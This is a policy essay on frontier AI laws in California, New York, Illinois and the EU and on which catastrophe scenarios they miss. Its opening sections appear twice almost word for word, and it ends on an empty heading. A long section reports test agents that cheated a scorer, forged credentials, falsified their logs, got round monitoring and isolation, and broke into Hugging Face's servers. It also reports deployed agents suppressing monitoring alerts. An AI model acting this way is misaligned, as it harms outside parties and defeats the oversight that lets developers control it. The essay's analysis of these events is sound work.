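# AI catastrophe scenarios that frontier AI laws do not reach

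## What the frontier AI laws cover

Frontier AI laws put duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each enacted one because lawmakers fear that such a model could contribute to a disaster. None of these laws requires a company to get safety approval before training a model. They mainly require the developer to study its own model, write down what it found and what it will do about it, and tell the public or an official.

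Each law defines the dangers a developer has to study. The three states use nearly identical definitions, which describe a fairly specific kind of event, while the EU's definition is much looser. Researchers have described many other routes to catastrophe, such as a company's leaders using their own model to seize power, military use, one flawed model failing in thousands of organisations on the same day, or a slow handover of decisions to machines without any dramatic event. Whether a law covers any of these depends on a few phrases in it.

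### Two laws in force, two about to be

As of December 5, 2026, only the Californian and European laws are in force. New York's and Illinois's both start on January 1, 2027.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI legislation. The act has two tiers of company. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) to train, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on the large ones, which must:

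- write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it guards unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how it manages danger from internal use, its own use of the model;
- publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising the risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them;
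- send the state a summary of any assessment of internal-use risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule;
- report "critical safety incidents", a defined set of events such as a death after a loss of control, within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if somebody is in imminent danger.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a shorter transparency report, including details such as the release date and intended uses. No frontier developer may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff for reporting it.

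California's attorney general can seek a modest penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only from large frontier developers. The penalty applies to failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident, and breaking one's own framework, but it does not apply to causing a catastrophe.

New York amended its frontier AI law to nearly match California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed the bill making them in 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More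 Closely with California Law* lists the main changes: California's revenue test replaced a test based on computing power, the maximum penalties fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the start date moved to January 2027.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's law in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires them only to describe their approach. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them and whom to contact, and pay for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will run the scheme. The act contains no whistleblower protections.

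Illinois followed when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the requirements for transparency reports, 72-hour incident reports and ownership statements start in January 2027. The framework duty and a yearly audit by a firm with no financial stake in the developer start a year later. The auditor has access to unredacted documents and checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on frameworks and reports. The developer must then publish a redacted copy of the result. Because the audit only checks compliance with the act, it does not cover dangers that the act leaves out.

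The EU's AI Act is a far larger law, but only its duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" matter here. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, these include notifying the Commission, assessing and mitigating risk, and reporting incidents. The duties began on August 2, 2025, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission can demand documents, get access to models for testing, require corrective measures and fine providers (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has changed parts of the Act, and the European Commission's *Article 53* gives the text as of July 27, 2026.

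| Law | Start | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits January 1, 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
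| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | August 2, 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 | 2 to 15 days by type of harm, under the Code of Practice | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### The states' definition, piece by piece

In the three states, nearly everything the laws require depends on the term "catastrophic risk". The laws define the framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, the risk summaries in the transparency report cover catastrophic-risk assessments, and the quarterly notes to the state cover catastrophic risk from internal use. If a danger falls outside the term, a developer can leave it out of all these documents and still comply.

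A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to mass casualties or enormous property damage. The harm must occur in a single incident in which the model does one of three listed things. Each of these conditions narrows the definition.

These laws cover a risk only if it comes from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. "Storage" covers stolen weights, and "use" covers models the company has never released. A hospital or bank that runs someone else's model is not a frontier developer and has no duties under these laws, although harm done with the model may still trace back to the developer's decision to deploy it. New York and Illinois define the "person" who can be a developer as an individual, a company or some other nongovernmental group, so their laws would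 not cover a government that trained its own model. California's chapter has no such definition. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited universities.

The developer's conduct need only "materially contribute" to the harm, so the definition can be met even if a human criminal is the main cause. None of the three texts specifies how large a contribution must be to count as material, or who must be able to foresee the risk.

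The harm must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in total, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Property can be intangible, which plausibly includes money in accounts, data and trade secrets. All three laws expressly exclude a fall in the value of equity, so a stock market crash does not qualify, however large. Harms that cause no deaths, injuries or property loss, such as a stolen election, mass surveillance or the loss of a free press, do not qualify either.

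No state defines "a single incident". A model that releases one piece of malicious software has probably caused one incident, even if the damage spreads through thousands of firms over a month. Ten thousand separate frauds by copies of the same model look more like ten thousand incidents. California's legislature told courts to construe SB 53 liberally, which favours the wider reading in doubtful cases, but New York and Illinois left that instruction out. The phrase could also be read as applying only to the property damage mentioned just before it, in which case 51 deaths would count however they came about. I would not expect a court to accept this reading, since it would make the list of three kinds of conduct irrelevant to any disaster with enough victims.

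## What the frontier AI laws cover

Frontier AI laws put duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each enacted one because lawmakers fear that such a model could contribute to a disaster. None of these laws requires a company to get safety approval before it trains a model. They mainly require the developer to study its own model, write down what it found and what it will do about it, and share this with the public or an official.

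Each law defines the dangers a developer has to study. The three states use nearly identical definitions, which describe a fairly specific kind of event. The EU's definition is much looser. Researchers have described many other routes to catastrophe, including a company's leaders using their own model to seize power, military use, one flawed model failing in thousands of organisations on the same day, and a slow handover of decisions to machines without any dramatic event. Whether a law covers any of these depends on a few phrases in its text.

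### Two laws in force, two about to be

As of December 5, 2026, only the Californian and European laws are in force. New York's and Illinois's both start on January 1, 2027.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI legislation. The act has two tiers of company. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) to train, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on the large ones, which must:

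- write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it guards unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how it manages danger from internal use, its own use of the model;
- publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising the risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them;
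- send the state a summary of any assessment of internal-use risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule;
- report "critical safety incidents", a defined set of events such as a death after a loss of control, within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if somebody is in imminent danger.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a shorter transparency report with items like the release date and intended uses. No frontier developer may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff for reporting it.

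The penalties are modest. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and the penalty applies only to large frontier developers. They can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking their own framework, but not for causing a catastrophe.

New York amended its law to nearly match California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed the amending bill in 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align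 More Closely with California Law* lists the main changes: California's revenue test replaced a test based on computing power, a first violation now costs at most $1 million instead of $10 million, later ones cost at most $3 million instead of $30 million, and enforcement moved to January 2027.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, still differs from California's law in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires only a description of the approach. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them and whom to contact, and must pay for a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that will administer the act. The act has no whistleblower protections.

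Illinois followed when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state to require outside audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, transparency reports, 72-hour incident reports and ownership statements start in January 2027. The framework duty and a yearly audit by a firm with no financial stake in the developer start a year later. The auditor gets unredacted documents and checks whether the developer has met its duties on frameworks and reports, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the result. Because the audit checks compliance with the act, it will not cover dangers that the act leaves out.

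The EU's AI Act is a far larger law, but only its duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" matter here. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* says they include notifying the Commission, assessing and mitigating risk, and reporting incidents. Nobody could enforce them until August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to demand documents, get access to models for testing, require corrective measures and fine providers (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has meanwhile changed parts of the Act, and the European Commission's *Article 53* gives the text as of July 27, 2026.

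| Law | Start | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits January 1, 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
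| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | August 2, 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 | 2 to 15 days by type of harm, under the EU's voluntary code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### The states' definition, piece by piece

In the three states, nearly every requirement depends on the term "catastrophic risk". The laws define the framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, the transparency report includes summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, and the quarterly notes to the state cover catastrophic risk from internal use. If a danger falls outside the term, a developer can leave it out of all these documents and still comply.

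A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to mass casualties or enormous property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three listed things.

To be covered by these laws, a risk must come from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. "Storage" covers stolen weights, and "use" covers models that the company has never released. A hospital or bank that runs someone else's model is not a frontier developer and has no duties under these laws, although the harm may still trace back to the developer's decision to deploy the model. New York and Illinois also define the "person" who can be a developer as an individual, a company or some other nongovernmental group, so a government that trained its own model would apparently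 not be covered. California's chapter has no such definition.

The developer's conduct must "materially contribute" to the harm, so a case can meet the definition even if a human criminal is the main cause. None of the three texts specifies how large a contribution must be to count as material, or who must be able to foresee the risk.

The harm must be more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Property can be intangible, which plausibly includes money in accounts, data and trade secrets, but all three legislatures excluded falls in the value of equity, so a stock market crash doesn't count, however large. Harms that involve neither casualties nor property damage or loss, such as a stolen election or mass surveillance, are also excluded.

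No state defines "a single incident". A model that releases one piece of malicious software has probably caused one incident, even if the damage spreads through thousands of firms over a month. Ten thousand separate frauds by copies of the same model look more like ten thousand incidents. California's legislature instructed courts to construe SB 53 liberally, which favours the wider reading in doubtful cases. New York and Illinois left that instruction out. One could also read the words about a single incident as applying only to the property damage that comes just before them, in which case 51 deaths would count however they came about. A court is unlikely to accept this reading, since it would make the list of conduct irrelevant to any disaster with enough victims.

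That list (the "listed conduct") is closed. The model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or do what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

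The definition covers help with a weapon even when a person directs every step, but it covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without "meaningful" human supervision. If a hacker steers a model throughout an attack on a power grid, the attack is outside the definition no matter how many people die. This is odd, because the California legislature's findings name AI-enabled hacking as one of the dangers that prompted the act. The word "meaningful" narrows the gap somewhat, since a hacker who gives a model a target in the evening and comes back in the morning has arguably not supervised the attack. No court has ruled on how far that argument extends.

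Evading control does not have to involve a crime, and the "or" in "developer or user" suggests that evading either one is enough. The list of crimes is short and omits arson, kidnapping, bribery, election fraud and treason.

Finally, the laws exclude risks that come from information the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the laws' term for a general-purpose model), from lawful activity of the federal government, or from the model's combination with other software where the model itself did not materially contribute. The software exclusion changes little because the definition already requires material contribution, but the federal exclusion narrows the laws considerably. In California, a separate clause also makes the entire act inapplicable where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract.

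California's whistleblower protections cover more models than the rest of its frontier AI law because they refer to a "foundation model" instead of a "frontier model". A safety employee can therefore also report a catastrophic risk from a frontier developer's smaller models, but the potential harm must still meet the law's threshold, come from a single incident and involve the conduct the law lists.

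### Six questions, and a case that passes

The definition converts into a list of questions for any scenario:

1. Does the risk come from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model?
2. Is the risk foreseeable and material, and would the developer's conduct materially contribute to the harm?
3. Would more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or would property worth more than $1 billion be lost or damaged?
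4. Would the harm arise from a single incident?
5. Would the model give expert help with a mass-casualty weapon, commit a cyberattack or one of the four crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade control?
6. Is the scenario free of all three exclusions?

One "no" is enough to take a scenario out.

Suppose a man with some laboratory training asks a publicly available frontier model for help with a pathogen, and the model corrects his mistakes as an expert colleague would. He releases the resulting pathogen in a railway station, and 80 people fall seriously ill, which is above the law's threshold of 50. The developer trained and deployed the model. The risk was foreseeable, since biological attacks are another danger that California's legislature named in its findings. One release is one incident on any sensible reading, even if people fall ill over several weeks. The law's list of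 covered conduct includes expert help with creating or releasing a biological weapon, even if a human is in charge throughout.

The developer's best defence is the exclusion for public information. It might work if the model only repeated what was in textbooks, but it looks much weaker where the model diagnosed this man's particular errors, because that diagnosis was not publicly available in substantially similar form.

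So a large developer has to consider this case beforehand. Its framework must cover how it tests for such capabilities and what it does when it finds them, and its transparency report must summarise the results. After the attack, it must report to California within 15 days of discovering what happened and, from January, to New York and Illinois within 72 hours.

Small changes to the facts would take the case outside the laws. Exactly 50 victims would be too few to meet the harm threshold. If the model had been trained with half the threshold amount of computing, it would not be a frontier model, even if it gave the same advice. If the man had built a conventional bomb with the model's help, the weapon would not be on the list.

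### The EU's definition and its code

Article 3(65) of the EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The definition is quoted in *Article 55*, part of an annotated copy of the Act hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the string of businesses that build on a model. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no casualty threshold and does not require a single incident or listed conduct. *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage in the same copy, gives an expressly non-exhaustive list of examples, from major accidents to effects on democratic processes and economic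 security.

The pathogen case easily fits the definition of systemic risk, and on their face, so do many cases that fail the states' tests. The main limit is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. If an older or weaker model would do the same damage, a provider can argue that the risk is not systemic. But the definition also mentions reach, which suggests that wide adoption can matter as much as raw ability, and this is in tension with the capability requirement.

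The EU rules cover more models than the states' laws do. Under *Article 51*, the rules apply to a model if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' figure. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and warned that hundreds of models may soon pass the threshold.

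Their warning accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the EU's Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, and a provider may show compliance by other appropriate methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The provider must still assess and mitigate possible systemic risks from the development, marketing or use of the model, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* sets out.

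A provider that signs the Code must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

Three of these have rough counterparts in the states' list, but manipulation has none. Unlike the states' version, the European cyber risk has no condition about human oversight, so it covers the hacker at the power grid.

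Beyond these four, the provider must list its own candidates from five very broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. It must draw on the drafters' examples, which include critical infrastructure, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. The drafters also listed possible sources of risk, such as a model colluding with other AI systems. The provider examines the nature and sources of each candidate and decides which are systemic risks from its model.

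Once the provider has identified a risk as systemic, it must develop scenarios, test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. If it decides that a risk such as concentration of power is not systemic for this model, the analysis can stop there. It must still explain in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, how it chose its list of systemic risks, so officials can see the reasoning and challenge it. Even if the provider lists another risk as systemic, the standard is looser than for the four. The provider must define measurable tiers for the four, based on what the model can do, but may choose different criteria for other risks if tiers do not suit them.

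It is also uncertain how far the EU AI Act covers models that stay inside the company. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from an association of privacy professionals, stresses that the Act applies only to models on the EU market and excludes research and prototyping before that point. But a provider can place a model on the market without selling it, by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal processes, but the exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. A company that runs its own operations on an unreleased model may therefore be covered, while one that is still experimenting with it probably is not. Signatories of the Code go further and recognise that they should assess risk throughout development. The states'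 definition expressly covers a developer's own use.

### What counts as a gap

A law can miss a scenario in three ways: the developer may have no duty to assess the danger beforehand, the developer may have no duty to tell anyone when the harm occurs, or officials may lack the power to act even if they know about it. A law can have one of these gaps without the others. For example, a European provider that sets aside a risk as not systemic may still have to report a death its model led to, because the Code's reporting duty starts at a single death, with no minimum of 50.

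Even in the pathogen case, none of the three state acts lets an official order a company to withdraw a dangerous model. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate without a current ownership statement, but that rule is unrelated to the model's safety, and the penalty is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. The closest substitute for a withdrawal power is the penalty for a company that breaks its own framework. The attorney general can sue if a company releases a model that gives expert help with pathogens after promising in writing to hold it back, but has less to enforce if the company promised less. The Commission has much stronger powers. When the AI Office finds serious systemic risk, it can require mitigation, restrict the model's availability, or have the provider withdraw or recall it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

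Other laws may also cover harms that a frontier statute omits. All three state acts preserve other duties and remedies, so criminal law, negligence suits and industry-specific rules still apply. Someone who thinks those are adequate can accept every omission in the definition without much worry. One objection is that most of them operate after the damage has occurred, while frameworks and risk assessments are meant to find problems earlier.

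The state laws provide limited ways to update what they cover. New York's new office may consider further reporting and publication requirements. It and its Illinois counterpart can recommend changes to the law in their yearly reports, which begin in 2028 and 2029. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but the law does not require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

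## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, without any human telling them to. An agent is a model that uses software tools and works through many steps on its own. California's legislature had named AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers that led it to pass SB 53, and the break-in involved both. But nobody was hurt, and no published account suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion, so the case shows how the laws treat dangerous conduct that does little harm.

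### What the agents did

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI was testing two models' hacking skill with ExploitGym. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. Each agent had to exploit a particular software weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet.

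The isolation failed. Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through an internal service and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

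The agents apparently wanted to cheat on the test. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and within hours the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI had never set up that check. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked. When METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully.

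Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few considered alerting a human, but METR found none that tried to do so.

OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the processes that handle its datasets), gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, but OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

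OpenAI's staff had seen several warning signs. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and getting onto the internet when they should not have. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the internal service. OpenAI made repairs and restarted the tests on July 7.

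The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible, and it said so publicly on July 21.

METR's account has some limits. OpenAI set the dates the analysis covered, agreed with METR on the questions to answer, and could remove non-public information. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. It did not assess how much security damage was done, so those figures come from the two companies involved.

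### SB 53's four triggers

California's was the only state frontier law in force in July. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident that a developer must report:

| Reportable event | The July break-in |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury | No injury |
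| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Some harm, apparently far below the law's thresholds |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputable |

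All four require a frontier model. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so both probably exceed the computing threshold.

The injury condition settles the first and third triggers. The second is slightly less clear, but OpenAI would very likely win a dispute over it. The act defines a catastrophic risk by the scale of its outcome, and it is hard to see how such a risk has materialised if the outcome never happened. The agents did carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evade their developer's control, both of which are on the law's list of conduct. Someone could argue that a catastrophic risk "materialises" as soon as such conduct causes any harm, even if the harm is smaller than feared. California's instruction to construe the act liberally gives this reading some support.

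### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The fourth trigger requires no harm, so whether OpenAI had to report probably depends on it.

The best evidence that the agents met it is what they did to OpenAI's own systems. In June, agents gained administrator rights on the internal service using a forged credential. METR found that in July agents often reasoned about how to get around automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, for instance by faking routine health checks. They also built a tool that made their records show one command while they ran another. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained false entries of this kind.

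OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to find out whether agents would deceive OpenAI, so the exception for evaluations does not clearly apply. As for increased risk, hundreds of agents had just coordinated a real cyberattack over more than two days with no human in charge. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

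There is a reasonable case that the trigger was not met. The agents falsified records to fool a scorer, and a program that grades a test is not obviously a "control" or "monitoring". The false entries METR saw were small experiments. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The clearest lies METR found, such as a harmless-sounding description on a malicious code change, were aimed at Hugging Face, but the trigger covers only deception of the developer. OpenAI could also say that forging a credential is ordinary hacking, which the test was meant to draw out. And it could point to its finding that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour.

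Some of these defences are weaker than they look. The act refers to deceptive techniques "against the frontier developer" and does not require that a human be fooled. A forged credential defeats an access control even if only a machine reads it. The argument that the research model was never meant for release is also weak, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's own use of its models.

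The hardest element to prove is "materially increased catastrophic risk". The act does not specify what the increase is measured against, and the developer makes the first judgment. If OpenAI already believed that its models could do this, it might argue that the attack confirmed a known risk and did not increase it. An outsider might reply that almost no one else had known that 700 agents could cooperate on an attack. A cautious developer would have reported the attack, but a reluctant one would have had an argument for not doing so.

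A later discovery seems closer to what the legislature had in mind. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Because these agents were deployed, the exception for evaluations would be harder to invoke.

### Whether OpenAI told the state

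If the break-in was reportable and OpenAI discovered it on July 20, the 15-day deadline for reporting it was August 4. Nobody outside OpenAI and the state government appears to know whether OpenAI submitted a report. These reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the act exempts them from the state's public-records law. The office's first annual summary is due on January 1, 2027, but it will contain only anonymised and aggregated data.

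The state had other ways to find out. Members of the public can report incidents to the same office, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself. OpenAI's regular summaries of internal-use risk could also include lessons from the July break-in. SB 53 also protects safety employees who tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no reportable incident has occurred.

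### The lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16. According to Xinhua, the suit is based on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to monitor its experiments adequately, ignored warning signs and misled the public about safety. He also called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

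OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Neither Xinhua nor Boone mentions a claim under SB 53. The case could still include one, because a violation of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Under SB 53, Bonta could also claim, without having to show harm, that OpenAI broke its own safety framework or made materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

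Unlike SB 53, the older laws let Bonta seek a court order. He is asking the court to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. He also wants each of the two OpenAI entities he is suing to pay $2,500 per violation, and he wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the practices.

The state's lawsuit is good evidence that general law already covers much of what the frontier statutes leave out, because the state could sue without 51 casualties. But it sued four months after the attack, and after OpenAI had made the incident public. The nuisance claim also depends on a judge accepting that careless AI testing interferes with a public right.

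### Europe's five-day deadline

The EU's rules fit the break-in much better, provided that they apply to it at all. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act's general definition of a serious incident is still about harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets deadlines for a first report, which run from when the provider learns that its model was involved:

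- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

The five-day category requires no injury and no minimum financial loss. OpenAI has signed the Code. If the duty applied, the company's first report was due around July 25, ten days before any California deadline.

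The dispute is about whether the duty applied. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers argue the Act does not cover the companies' tests, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The argument fits OpenAI's case well, since the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

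The first of at least three replies is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were real. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not plan such a trial.

A second reply is that the agents also used GPT-5.6. OpenAI sells a version of that model, so it can less easily argue that the model has not reached the market. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, which may be enough to support this reply. OpenAI would answer that the agents ran a special configuration with reduced safeguards, and that testing it was a separate research activity.

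The third reply is that a provider's duty to assess systemic risks extends to a model's development. That duty would mean very little if every test inside the company were exempt. But this argument applies only to models that eventually reach the market, so a pure research prototype might still fall outside the duty.

The Commission seems to think it has a case. In October, Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that the AI Office had asked for information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The requests went to OpenAI and to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes them as the first test of the rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*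 (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, the AI Office sent them because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The topics are broad enough that the Commission could build a case on how the companies protect and monitor their marketed models, without proving that the rules covered a particular test.

Formal investigations could begin in December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*), though the decision may slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The reporting duty was in force in July, but the Commission could not yet enforce it, so OpenAI may contest any fine for what happened then.

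### Harm as a measure of danger

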